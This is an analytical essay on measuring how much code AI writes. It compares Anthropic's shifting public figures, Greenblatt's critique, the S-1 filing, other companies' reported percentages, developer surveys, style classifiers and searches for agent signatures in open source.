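Suppose Claude wrote the shop's faulty delivery rule, `if order_total > 50:`, and a programmer corrected `>` to `>=` before committing it. Windsurf's method would credit the programmer with one byte and the AI with the other 20. Anthropic's dashboard would probably credit Claude with the whole line and the programmer with nothing, because it withdraws credit only when a developer's version differs from Claude's by more than 20%. If the programmer had rewritten a quarter of the line, Claude would get no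 credit for the three quarters that it wrote.

The opposite case is common in older codebases, where a person wrote the faulty line years ago and Claude now adds the missing character. A diff shows a changed line as one line removed and one added, so any method that counts added lines can credit Claude with a full line for one character. If Claude spends a few minutes renaming a function that the shop uses in 3,000 places, such a method can credit it with 3,000 lines, even though people wrote nearly all the text in them.

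A count of added lines misses deletions. If Claude removes 5,000 unneeded lines, it may do more good than by adding 5,000, but the count doesn't change. Cognition admits that its metric has this weakness. Cursor records additions and deletions separately. In the sample commit in Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API*, AI accounts for 90 of the 120 lines added and 15 of the 30 lines deleted, so AI's share is 75% of the additions, 50% of the deletions or 70% of all changed lines.

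### One month, four percentages

Suppose the shop has grown into a large company and merges 100,000 lines of code in a month. It credits 80,000 of them to Claude. Its programmers wrote 12,000 by hand, and ordinary generators, which produce code by fixed rules without AI, made the other 8,000. That month the staff also used 150,000 lines of scripts that they never merged, and Claude wrote 145,000 of those.

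| Code counted | Claude's lines | All lines | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | 80,000 | 100,000 | 80% |
| Merged code without generated lines | 80,000 | 92,000 | 87% |
| Merged code and scripts | 225,000 | 250,000 | 90% |
| Merged code and scripts without generated lines | 225,000 | 242,000 | 93% |

The shop could defend any of these figures. Readers might take the 80% to mean that people wrote the other 20% by hand, when they wrote 12%. The 90% fairly describes how the staff produce code, but 60% of the lines it is based on never became part of the shop's software. Scripts also help explain the gap between Anthropic's own figures of 80% and 90%. Anthropic says the merged figure is conservative because of automatically generated lines and gaps in its attribution.

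So far the example assumes that the shop knows who wrote each line. If its logs don't label 5,000 of Claude's merged lines as Claude's, those lines still count toward the total but not toward Claude's portion, and Claude's calculated share of merged code drops from 80% to 75%.

Other errors make Claude's contribution look larger than it was. If Claude writes another 250,000 lines of scripts for experiments that nobody needed, the broadest count rises from 90% to 95%, but the shop's customers notice no difference. Redwood Research warned of this effect because AI makes it easy to generate large amounts of code with very little value.

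Long-winded code has the same effect on merged lines. If a good programmer could have done the work of Claude's 80,000 lines in 40,000, a version of Claude that wrote as concisely would have a share of 67% for the same work. Even in well-written code, some lines can be more valuable than others. Cognition says that AI is more likely to write boilerplate, the repetitive code that most programs need, and that there is often ten or a hundred times as much boilerplate as core logic. The programmers' 12,000 lines might therefore include much of the month's hardest work.

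Counting pull requests could produce another figure. If a company merged 500 pull requests and 475 contained at least one line by Claude, it could accurately say that 95% of its pull requests involved AI, even if people had written most of the code in many of them.

### New code and existing code

Rao's words, "90 plus percent of our code", could refer to the code Anthropic is writing now or to all the code it has. The methods above measure new code, and AI's share of existing code can be very different.

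Suppose the shop had 2 million lines of handwritten code before the month in the table. If all 100,000 merged lines are additions, it now has 2.1 million lines, of which Claude wrote 80,000. Claude wrote 80% of the month's merged code but less than 4% of the whole codebase. After a year at the same pace, Claude would have written 960,000 of 3.2 million lines, or 30%, and its share would reach half after almost three years.

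Claude's share of the codebase would grow faster if new code replaced old code. If every merged line replaced a handwritten one, the codebase would stay at 2 million lines and Claude's share would reach 48% after a year. The share would grow more slowly if the shop often replaced Claude's own recent work, because rewriting a feature five times adds to the count of new code each time but leaves only one version in the codebase. To measure AI's share of existing code, a company would have to trace the origin of every surviving line, including those written before it kept records of AI use.

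Figures for a project's whole history can be low for the same reason. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines 205 code repositories with recorded AI coding sessions. In the median repository, AI had written 0% of all commits since the project began, and the highest share was 55.6%. Some of the zeros may reflect missing signatures, but a project with years of handwritten commits would have a low share even if its developers had recently switched to agents. The paper focuses on Extractor, a program whose code is 100% AI-written. A team could easily match that figure on a program it started with agents last month, but not on ten-year-old software, even if it used agents just as heavily.

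## Anthropic's published figures, from the 2025 forecast to the 2026 stock-market filing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 90% as a forecast fourteen months before Rao's podcast remark. Over the next year and a half, Anthropic's leaders, staff and documents gave various figures for Claude's share of the company's code. The figures often referred to different code, and only one came with a definition.

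### The forecast of March 2025

In an interview in March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He added that a programmer would still have to specify what a program should do and make the overall design decisions. Redwood Research quotes the passage and notes that people often misread it. Amodei expected the 90%, but he only raised the possibility of nearly 100%.

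Amodei also didn't say whose code he meant. About six months later, a column in The Information took the forecast to cover "all code", which would include code at banks, hospitals and game studios as well as AI companies. The forecast was much less accurate on that reading than if he meant only his own company's code.

By Anthropic's later count, Claude had written a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Even for Anthropic alone, Amodei was therefore predicting a rise from perhaps 3% to 90% in about half a year.

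### "Absolutely true", then "not uniformly"

In September 2025, when the six months were up, Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". He complained that people had thought his forecast false because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. That would be a poor test, since the forecast hadn't predicted layoffs on that scale. But his range was too wide to show whether the forecast had come true, because people write three times as much of the code at 70% as they do at 90%.

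In October, Amodei went further in a conversation with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. He recalled the forecast and said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic. Amodei said this was true "on many teams", but "not uniformly".

The second answer is a much weaker claim than the first. If Claude writes 90% of the code on a third of the teams and 30% on the others, and all teams produce the same amount, it writes 50% of the company's code. News articles mostly reported the first answer. Around the same time, an Anthropic employee at The Curve, an AI conference, also said that AI wrote 90% of the company's code.

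### Greenblatt's check

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examined these claims the same month. He interpreted the forecast generously, as a statement about Anthropic only. He chose to count the kind of code that Anthropic's employees write or might otherwise have written, probably as measured by what they commit to the relevant repositories.

Greenblatt's test excludes the programs that a model writes as practice while Anthropic trains it. These can be so numerous that counting them could push the AI's share close to 100% at any company that trains coding models. The test probably also excludes scripts that someone runs once and never merges. It does include code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, if it is the kind of code people do write, such as a web page for viewing the results of an experiment.

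This check produced the company-wide estimates mentioned earlier, that Claude wrote about 50% of merged lines and probably closer to 90% than to 50% of all useful code. Greenblatt also believed that Claude wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams.

The gap between the two company-wide estimates implies that Anthropic's staff used a lot of code that they never merged. If they merged 100 lines, 50 of them by Claude, and Claude wrote all the unmerged code they used, about 67 unmerged lines would bring Claude's share of the total to 70%, the midpoint between 50% and 90%. Reaching 90% would take 400. Either amount is conceivable at a research lab, which is why Greenblatt warned that the result depends heavily on exactly what one includes.

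He relied on Amodei's public statements, the employee's claim at The Curve and private discussions with Anthropic employees. He gave no internal counts, and readers can't tell how many employees he spoke to or how much of the company they could see. He had also expected the forecast to fail, so he wasn't a neutral judge. The 50% figure is best treated as an informed guess by someone with good contacts.

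Greenblatt concluded that the forecast was probably false in a straightforward sense, and that the employee's claim was false too. He suspected that Amodei had only a vague idea of the share and had expressed it misleadingly. He was bothered less by the missed date than by Amodei calling the forecast true and never clearly withdrawing that statement.

He also estimated how badly the forecast had missed. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months, and he took it to imply about a 65% chance that it would happen within six, leaving 35% for a miss. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two forecasters' probabilities for the actual outcome is one measure, in bits, of how much better one did than the other. Someone who had put the chance of a miss at 75% would beat Amodei by log₂(0.75/0.35), or about 1.1 bits.

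Greenblatt thought he would have won by a little over one bit, although he had not published a full set of probabilities beforehand. A one-bit lead means that he considered the actual outcome about twice as likely as Amodei did. A single result like that is modest evidence against a forecaster's skill. Greenblatt guessed that AI would reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after the forecast.

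### The case for a more charitable reading

Amodei's defenders can cite Greenblatt's own estimates, under which the forecast may have been true, or nearly true, by October 2025 if all useful code counts. Counting this way is reasonable at a research lab, where a program that runs only once can produce an important result. Greenblatt considers this broad count legitimate if the speaker makes clear that he is using it.

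Amodei also corrected himself as soon as Benioff pressed him, and Greenblatt concedes that someone who read the whole exchange carefully could get roughly the right idea. Amodei was right about the direction, since Claude's share rose very quickly, from almost nothing to about half of merged lines within eight months if Greenblatt's estimate is correct.

Amodei did not mention scripts or particular teams when he made the forecast, and most people who hear that AI writes 90% of the code will think of the code in a company's software. If he could choose the definition afterward, the forecast could hardly have failed. It is fairer to say that he was wrong about the date if his words are taken in their ordinary sense, and possibly right if they are taken more broadly.

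Greenblatt praised Amodei for making a prediction that others could check, and asked for more such predictions with clearer terms.

### More than 80% of merged lines

The public figures did not become much clearer over the winter. In January 2026, Nolan reported that Boris Cherny put AI's share of his own code at 100%, while an Anthropic spokesperson gave a company-wide range of 70 to 90%. Cherny's figure is weak evidence about the average engineer. The spokesperson's range was the same one Amodei gave in September, so it indicated no change in four months.

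Anthropic published a more precise figure in June, in *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase.

The report's third footnote reconciles this figure with the leaders' 90%, which also covers scripts and experimental code. It describes the 90% as "publicly estimated", so by the company's own description, Rao repeated an estimate with a wider scope.

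Anthropic did not publish how much merged and unmerged code it had, so the explanation can't be checked. If Claude wrote every line of the unmerged scripts and experiments, there would have to be as many unmerged lines as merged ones to raise its share from 80% of merged code to 90% of all code. If it wrote 95% of them, there would have to be twice as many. Both amounts are plausible at a company that runs experiments all day.

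The gaps in attribution and the automatically generated lines could also account for much of the difference. If half of the remaining 20% were automatically generated, excluding those lines would raise Claude's share from 80% to 89%, even without counting any scripts.

Both of these errors make Claude's share look smaller. Anthropic did not discuss errors that would make it look larger, such as giving Claude credit for a whole line when it changed only one character. Those errors may be small, but "conservative" in the footnote is Anthropic's judgment, and outsiders can't confirm it.

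The low starting point may also be an undercount, because code that employees pasted from a chatbot before Claude Code came out is hard to trace. If Anthropic's count missed much of it, the true share in early 2025 was higher than the low single digits, and the later rise was a little less steep, though still very steep.

The May figure supports Greenblatt's estimate over Amodei's first answer to Benioff in the dispute of October 2025. If Claude had already been writing 90% of merged code that October, its recorded share would have stayed about the same or fallen over the next seven months, even though the models had improved and engineers were delegating more to them. A rise from about 50% to more than 80% is more plausible. This is not proof, because "more than 80%" could mean 89% and the count misses some of Claude's work.

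### The stock-market filing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a draft S-1, the registration document a company files before selling shares to the public. The public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), followed on 26 October. It puts Claude's share of contributions to the company's code in September at more than 90%, as Montoro (2026) reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*.

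A week later Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The amendment still included the statement about September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

The June report counts lines, while the filing counts "contributions", so the two figures may not be comparable, although the filing's may simply reflect four more months of progress. Montoro points out that Anthropic doesn't define "contributions", which could refer to lines, single modifications or whole sets of changes. The definition matters because AI's share of pull requests can be far higher than its share of lines. Anthropic also doesn't explain how much of Claude's code reaches production without a person altering it.

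A neighbouring sentence in the filing gives the volume of code that each engineer contributed "to our codebase", in Europa Press' Spanish translation. Volume suggests lines, and code contributed to a codebase is normally merged code. If "code" has the same meaning in both sentences, the 90% refers to merged lines, or something close to them, and does not include throwaway scripts. This is the most natural reading, but Anthropic had defined the measure in June and could easily have done so again in October.

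A share above 90% is believable on this reading, and Claude could have reached it without people writing any less code. Anthropic merged about seven times as many changes a day in early September as in May. If Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines in May, and then wrote all the additional lines as the total grew sevenfold, the other 20 lines would now be 20 out of 700, and Claude's share would be 97%. In practice generated code grows as well, and changes vary in size, so the real figure was probably lower.

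### Can the figures go on one chart?

The table puts the company's figures and Greenblatt's estimate in order of the period they describe.

| Period | Who gave the figure | Claude's share | Code counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic, in June 2026 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% | Code on "many teams" |
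| October 2025 | Greenblatt | About 50% | Merged lines, estimated |
| January 2026 | Spokesperson | 70–90% | The company's code, undefined |
| May 2026 | Rao | More than 90% | "Our code", undefined |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, in June 2026 | More than 80% | Merged lines attributed to Claude |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, in the S-1 | More than 90% | Code contributions, undefined |

A line through all of these figures would show Claude's share going up and down for a year, which almost certainly didn't happen. The figures for merged code alone make more sense, rising from a few percent to about 50% and then to more than 80%, although the middle one comes from someone outside Anthropic.

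The September 2026 figure probably belongs at the end of that line, but this is uncertain. Besides the undefined word, there is the problem that between May and September Anthropic replaced its code review tool and the system that stores its code. If the new systems are better at recording what Claude wrote, that explains part of the increase. The figures are also minimums, so a rise from "more than 80%" to "more than 90%" could be a rise from 89% to 91% or from 81% to 99%.

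If the filing refers to merged lines, Claude passed 90% by September 2026 at the latest, eighteen months after a forecast that it would do so within six. It may have passed 90% by May, if one ignores generated code and allows for gaps in attribution. Greenblatt's range of nine to fifteen months would then be either right or a few months too short.

### What Anthropic gains from a high figure

Anthropic sells Claude, and an engineering manager who hears that Claude writes nearly all the code at a leading AI company has a reason to buy it. The share may be high partly because Anthropic wants its staff to use the product. Greenblatt suggested that employees might use AI as much as possible to learn what it can do and to test it, even where it saves them little time.

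The timing gave the company another motive. Rao made his remark less than three weeks before Anthropic announced its draft filing. Eight days after the announcement, Rolfes (2026) asked in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the investment research company PitchBook, what the prospectus would have to show to justify a $965 billion valuation. When the filing became public, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", Anthropic's term for having each version of Claude help build the next. A high share of AI-written code suggests to investors that the plan is already working.

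Amodei also had a personal interest in the 90% figure, because it made his forecast look right. Greenblatt advised against putting much trust in Amodei's offhand statements without more official support, even on a question this simple.

Anthropic also has reason to be careful, because it asks governments and the public to believe its warnings about dangerous AI, and they will trust it less each time it exaggerates. In June it published a lower figure than its finance chief had given the month before, and explained the difference. It could have repeated the 90% if it only wanted to impress investors.

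A high figure can also be unwelcome to a company, because evidence in a risk report that AI is speeding up AI development can bring the company closer to its own safety thresholds. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined one of Anthropic's risk reports with access to internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement was not about the share of code, but it shows that an official document can be disputed and that the company's errors need not always exaggerate what its AI can do.

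### How much the filing's legal status adds

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over an untrue statement in its registration document if the statement would have mattered to a reasonable buyer of its shares. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Misremembering a percentage on a podcast is much less risky. Anthropic's lawyers therefore probably asked where the 90% figure came from before approving it.

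But nobody outside Anthropic has to confirm the number before the company files it. The S-1's cover carries the standard statement that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". It also warns that the information is incomplete and may change. According to Montoro, Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them.

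The threat of a lawsuit also deters false claims best when the claims are precise. An investor who wanted to show that Claude had written only 85% of "contributions" would first have to establish what a contribution was, and Anthropic could answer with any reasonable definition that made its number true. The legal risk makes it very unlikely that the company invented the figure, but readers can't infer from that risk which of several true figures it chose.

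### Greenblatt's request for an official figure

In October 2025, Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish the share in a more credible form, if it considered the number important, and to specify how it measured the share and what the number included. He suggested a system card, the document in which an AI company describes a new model's abilities and risks. He said he believed precise claims in Anthropic's system cards because the company had more ways of keeping falsehoods out of them. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 already contained a survey of how employees used the model.

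The June report meets much of this request. It gives the figure's unit and date, limits it to code that reached production, and notes two weaknesses. It also corrects the impression that the 90% figure measured merged code, eight months after Greenblatt had complained about that impression. It leaves out the rule for attributing a line to Claude, the size of the gaps and the amount of generated code, and "more than 80%" is not very precise.

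The S-1 carries more legal weight but is less precise. It doesn't explain what Anthropic counted, so readers have to rely on the June footnote, though the definition may have changed by September. A monthly series with a single definition would have been more useful to Greenblatt, even if its percentages were lower.

An outside check would be possible in principle. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to internal information, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential details that could help other AI developers move faster. The rule for counting Claude's lines seems unlikely to help a competitor much, and Anthropic already publishes such a rule for the dashboard it offers customers.

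## What other companies report and what outside measurements find

At least a dozen companies besides Anthropic have given a figure for how much of their code AI writes. Google's figures go back furthest. Futurism's *This helps our engineers do more and move faster* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying on an earnings call in October 2024 that more than a quarter of new code was "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers". Investors wanted to hear figures like this, and McKenna (2024) wrote that some critics had accused the big technology companies of praising AI on such calls without reporting any tangible effect on productivity or savings.

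Pichai's number then rose from about 30% in April 2025 to 50% that autumn and 75% in April 2026, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. The 75% seems to be Google's latest figure, since EconoTimes still cited it in late October in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a range in April 2025, and Chan (2026), in *How Much Code Is Written by AI in 2026?*, found no update since.

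Most of the other figures in the table come from TechSpot's roundup of May 2026. Snap's figure comes from Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, and OpenAI's comes from ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI* (2026), a report on a conference talk. Quotation marks show a company's own words, and reporters paraphrased the rest.

| Company and date | Figure | Wording | What it counts | Source |
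|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2024 | More than 25% | "generated by AI, then reviewed and accepted by engineers" | New code | Futurism |
| Google, April 2025 | About 30% | AI generates it | New code | Kanchwala |
| Google, autumn 2025 | 50% | AI generates it | New code | EconoTimes |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | "AI-generated and approved by engineers" | New code | Kanchwala |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20–30% | "written by software" | Code in its repositories, some projects | TechSpot |
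| Snap, April 2026 | At least 65% | AI generates it | New code | Jacobs |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 95% | Developers use Codex | People, not code | ShiftMag |
| Airbnb, by May 2026 | 60% | Chief executive's figure | Undefined | TechSpot |
| Shopify, by May 2026 | Well over half | AI writes it | The company's code | TechSpot |
| DoorDash, by May 2026 | Over half, likely near two-thirds | "well north of half" | Undefined | TechSpot |
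| Robinhood, by May 2026 | About 50% | Chief executive's estimate | Undefined | TechSpot |
| Compass, by May 2026 | 30–40% | AI produces it | New code | TechSpot |
| Fubo, by May 2026 | About 35% | Completed with AI | The company's code | TechSpot |
| Chime, by May 2026 | 29% to 84% in four months | AI-assisted | Code shipped | TechSpot |

### Which figures can be compared

The safest comparison is between Google and Snap, because both reported figures for new code in April 2026. Google reported 75% and Snap "at least 65%", but Snap's figure is only a minimum, so its actual share could be close to Google's or even higher. Compass's figure of 30 to 40% also refers to new code, and it is far enough below the other two that different counting rules are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

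Google's published figures probably don't all follow the same counting rule. Pichai's "more than a quarter" came only months after Google's engineers had published 50%, and AI use is unlikely to have fallen in between. The difference probably comes from how pasted text was counted. Pichai's 30% for April 2025 is close to the 28.7% that the engineers calculated for March when they included most pasted text in the total, so he was apparently using that stricter count.

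Google can't have reached 75% using that count unchanged, because it works poorly for agents. Google must have found some way to include agents' work, but it hasn't published its method. As at Windsurf, the change of formula may explain part of the increase, although AI use has surely grown too.

The percentage also depends on the kind of work. Jacobs reports that Google's engineers use Gemini, the company's own family of models, to refactor and migrate code as well as to write new features. A migration, such as moving a program to a newer version of a library, can make similar changes to thousands of lines, so one large migration could noticeably change the percentage for the month it is merged. Some staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, may also use Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, so Claude could have written a little of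 Google's AI-written code.

Microsoft's 20 to 30% is hard to compare with any of these figures because it is a year older than Google's 75%, Nadella limited it to some projects, and "written by software" could, read literally, include the code generators that programmers used long before AI. These qualifications tend to disappear when others repeat the figure. 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, for example, says that AI generates up to 30% of the company's code. The same article mentions a prediction by Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the share will reach 95% by 2030, but a forecast is not comparable to the reported figures.

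Chime's jump from 29% to 84% is the most dramatic of these figures, but it covers code changes that were only "assisted" by AI. If Chime counts a change as assisted whenever an agent contributed to it, giving every engineer an agent could produce the jump within weeks, even if people still wrote much of the code. OpenAI's 95% is the share of developers who use its coding agent, Codex, so someone who asks it one question a day counts the same as someone who writes no code by hand.

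Airbnb, Shopify, DoorDash and Robinhood gave round numbers without defining what they counted. The numbers suggest that AI writes about half of the code or more at several large consumer technology companies, but I wouldn't use them to rank the four companies. Honeycomb's figure of at least 82.6% for June 2026 is more specific, and it comes from a much smaller company.

The highest shares tend to come from new companies. Chan cites Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, who said in March 2025 that AI had written 95% of the codebase at about a quarter of the startups in one of its intakes. These teams of two to five people were shipping a first product and had no old code to lower the percentage, so the figure is a poor guide to what a bank or an airline could expect.

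The table also has a selection problem. Companies don't have to publish their share, and one where AI writes 10% of the code has little to gain from telling investors. Those that do publish probably have high figures, so averaging the table would overestimate the share at a typical company.

### Targets and performance reviews

Some companies have set goals for their staff's use of AI. Jacobs describes internal Meta documents that contain such goals. In certain groups, agents were to assist with 55% of code changes in the last quarter of 2025. On some teams, 65% of engineers were to use AI to write more than 75% of the code they committed in the first half of 2026.

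Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) summarized this as Meta aiming for levels similar to Google's by midyear. The target is looser than that. If all engineers on a team commit the same amount of code, and 65% of them use AI for just over three-quarters of it while the others use none, AI writes about 49% of the team's code:

```
0.65 × 0.75 = 0.49
```

The team would have met its target with a share well below Google's. Meta's percentages are targets, not results, so none of them belong in the table.

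Google has in some cases tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews, including for employees outside engineering. This can raise the share of code written by AI without making anyone more productive. For example, the fix for the online shop's delivery rule was to change `>` to `>=`. A programmer with the file open can do that in two seconds. If her manager looks at how much of her code comes from AI, she has a reason to describe the problem to an agent and wait a minute for the same change, because that raises the AI-written share.

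404 Media granted developers anonymity because many had signed confidentiality agreements or feared retaliation. It quoted a complaint that the quality of output matters less than "our willingness to participate". A designer at a midsized company described orders to use agents for broad changes across the codebase, with no way to judge whether so much code was well written or secure. The outlet sought out people under pressure, so its interviews can't show how common these experiences are.

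DX, which sells software for measuring the productivity of engineering teams, lists mandates to use AI among the causes of the sharp rise in AI-written code in spring 2026, along with better models, more convenient tools and growing experience. Nobody seems to have measured how many percentage points the mandates added. They may also do some good, because an engineer pushed into trying an agent may find it helpful and keep using it.

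In DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), the job-search company Indeed says AI adoption among its engineers rose from 25% to 97% even though it didn't require them to use the tools. Indeed suggested a target for completing a training course, then let the engineers decide whether they liked the tools.

### Asking developers

Every quarter, DX asks developers how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote, and averages the answers. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) reported that the average rose from 22% in the last quarter of 2025 to 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026, at more than 500 organizations. Among developers who used AI daily, it rose from 24.1% to 30.8%.

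A similar but much better-known figure comes from Laura Tacho, then DX's chief technology officer, who said at a conference in February 2026 that AI had written 26.9% of production code between November 2025 and February 2026. ShiftMag reported that the figure was based on data from about 4.2 million developers.

The 4.2 million is hard to believe as a count of people. The same ShiftMag article says that the research surveyed 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies. DX's *State of AI in Software Development* (2026), a later set of slides, gives 190,000 developers at more than 460 companies, with engineering departments of 50 to 10,000 people. For 460 companies to have 4.2 million developers, the average department would need more than 9,000 people, so nearly all would have to be close to the maximum size. With 190,000 developers, the average is about 410. Perhaps the larger number counts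 individual answers or records collected over time. A sample of 121,000 is still very large, and sample size isn't the estimate's main weakness.

The main weakness is that developers are guessing, since few keep track of how many of their merged lines came from an agent. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) acknowledges this and treats the answers as estimates of how much coding work developers delegate to AI, not as a literal measure of output. DX asks about code that AI generated "without major human rewrites", and each developer has to decide what counts as major. DX expects errors in both directions, because developers may forget work that agents did entirely on their own, or exaggerate if they think their employer rewards AI use.

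Averaging developers' answers can also give a different result from counting lines of code. Suppose one developer merges 900 lines, 90% of them from AI, and a colleague merges 100 lines, 10% of them from AI. Their average answer is 50%, but AI wrote 820 of the 1,000 lines, or 82%. The average answer is lower than AI's share of lines when heavy users of AI merge more code. According to DX's *ai assisted engineering q4 impact report 2025* (2025), daily users merged more pull requests than developers who used AI less often, so the survey could average developers' answers accurately and still understate AI's share of lines.

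DX's figure then almost doubled within one quarter. The result for April to June 2026 was 51.9% in the preliminary data and 52.7% in the full report in July. The median was around 50% for organizations of every size, so a few very large companies didn't cause the rise.

The July report also raised DX's earlier figures, from 22% to 24% for the last quarter of 2025 and from 27.4% to 34% for the first quarter of 2026. A different mix of companies or a revised calculation might explain the changes. The spring rise was 18 points from the revised first-quarter figure or 25 from the original, which is large in both cases. Anyone still quoting "about a quarter" in the summer was using a number that DX had replaced.

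In DX's *AI in engineering* (2026), a podcast about the July report, deputy chief technology officer Justin Reock described the 50% as merged code that AI had generated without human authorship. The June newsletter makes a weaker claim for the same measure, which is safer because the developers' answers aren't precise enough to support Reock's description. DX has promised to compare those answers with an automatic count. Its sample also leans toward organizations that have already paid for a system to measure developers' productivity, and such organizations may adopt new tools earlier than most.

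Other surveys give similar results. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) reports a survey of 7,258 web developers in which AI generated 56% of their code on average, up from 28% a year earlier. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its 47% figure from a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) found 42% in 2025 under a looser definition that includes code AI only assisted with. Sonar's respondents put the share at 6% for 2023 and expected 55% in 2026, which is close to what the other surveys then found.

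The surveys' agreement is only partly reassuring, because they will all be wrong in the same direction if developers everywhere tend to overestimate or underestimate what AI does for them. A benchmark by Jellyfish, which also sells measurement tools to engineering departments, gives some support from outside the surveys. It covers more than 700 companies and 20 million pull requests, according to Chan. In March 2026, 64% of those companies generated most of their code with AI assistance. This is a share of companies, not of code, but it would be surprising if the typical share of code were still only a quarter.

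### Training a program to recognize AI's style

Researchers can also estimate AI use from the code itself, without relying on what developers say. Code written by language models often has recognizable patterns, such as particular ways of naming things or writing comments, and a classifier can be trained to detect them. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, applied this method to Python code.

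The 2025 preprint *Who is using AI to code?* describes a classifier that labels functions, the named blocks of code that each carry out one task, as written by people or by AI. To train it, the researchers collected 4,000 functions written by people, including a random sample from GitHub that predated AI coding tools. They added human examples from later years because the classifier might otherwise have learned to tell old code from new and labeled any modern function as AI-written. For the AI-written examples, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to help produce functions, with prompts that asked for code matching a description.

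Daniotti and colleagues ran a trained classifier on more than 30 million GitHub commits by 160,097 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions by developers in the United States. The US lead over other countries was shrinking. The paper came out in 2026, but the preprint dates from June 2025, so the 29% is best read as a baseline from before coding agents were in wide use.

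No classifier is perfect, and its mistakes don't simply cancel out. The share it reports depends on how often it recognizes AI code and how often it mistakes human code for AI code:

```
reported share = (AI share × detection rate)
               + (human share × false-alarm rate)
```

Take an imaginary classifier that recognizes 90% of AI functions and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If AI really wrote 25% of the functions, it would report 22.5% from correct detections and 7.5% from false alarms, or 30% in total. If AI wrote none, it would still report 10%. Researchers who know both error rates can work backward to the true share:

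```
AI share = (reported share − false-alarm rate)
         / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)
```

With the imaginary rates, (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives 25% again. The correction works only if the error rates stay the same, and they probably won't. Newer models write differently from GPT-3.5 Turbo, people edit what the models produce, and programmers who read AI code all day may start to write like it. The team would have to retrain a 2025 classifier before using it on code from late 2026, and purely human examples are getting harder to find.

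The method works even on code whose author has said nothing about using AI, including code pasted from a chatbot. But it covers only public code. The 29% figure is for Python functions on GitHub, while most company code is in private repositories and often in other languages.

### Looking for traces that agents leave

Many agents sign their commits or work through their own accounts, and outsiders can search for these markers. The markers are usually genuine, but the search misses any agent work that lacks them.

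*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) measured how much the number of agent commits found depends on the search method. The study searched a collection of 180 million repositories in several ways and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in the October 2025 snapshot. Searching only for commits from the agent's own account, the sign most adoption studies rely on, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

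A study that counts only pull requests or only commits can rank the agents in the wrong order. Codex is the largest agent by pull requests but is almost absent from commits, and the reverse is true of Claude Code. Counting only pull requests misses 79% of the projects where Claude Code appears in commits, and counting only commits misses nearly every project that uses Codex.

Amplifying (2026) publishes a running index of this kind. By 30 November 2026, it had attributed 225.8 million pieces of public work to 22 agents, including about 187 million (83%) to Claude Code. The academic study found 886,122 commits by Claude Code in snapshots up to April, around 200 times fewer. Agent activity grew a lot between April and November, but a gap that large must come largely from differences in which repositories each project searches and what it counts as a sign of an agent's work.

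Amplifying describes its counts as minimums and warns that Claude Code's lead partly reflects how visible the agent is. According to its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), agents run from a terminal or on a company's servers sign their public work by default, while work done inside a code editor often appears under the developer's name alone.

None of these totals is a share of all activity on GitHub. Two hundred million pieces of work could be most of that activity or a small part of it, depending on how many commits people made in the same repositories over the same period.

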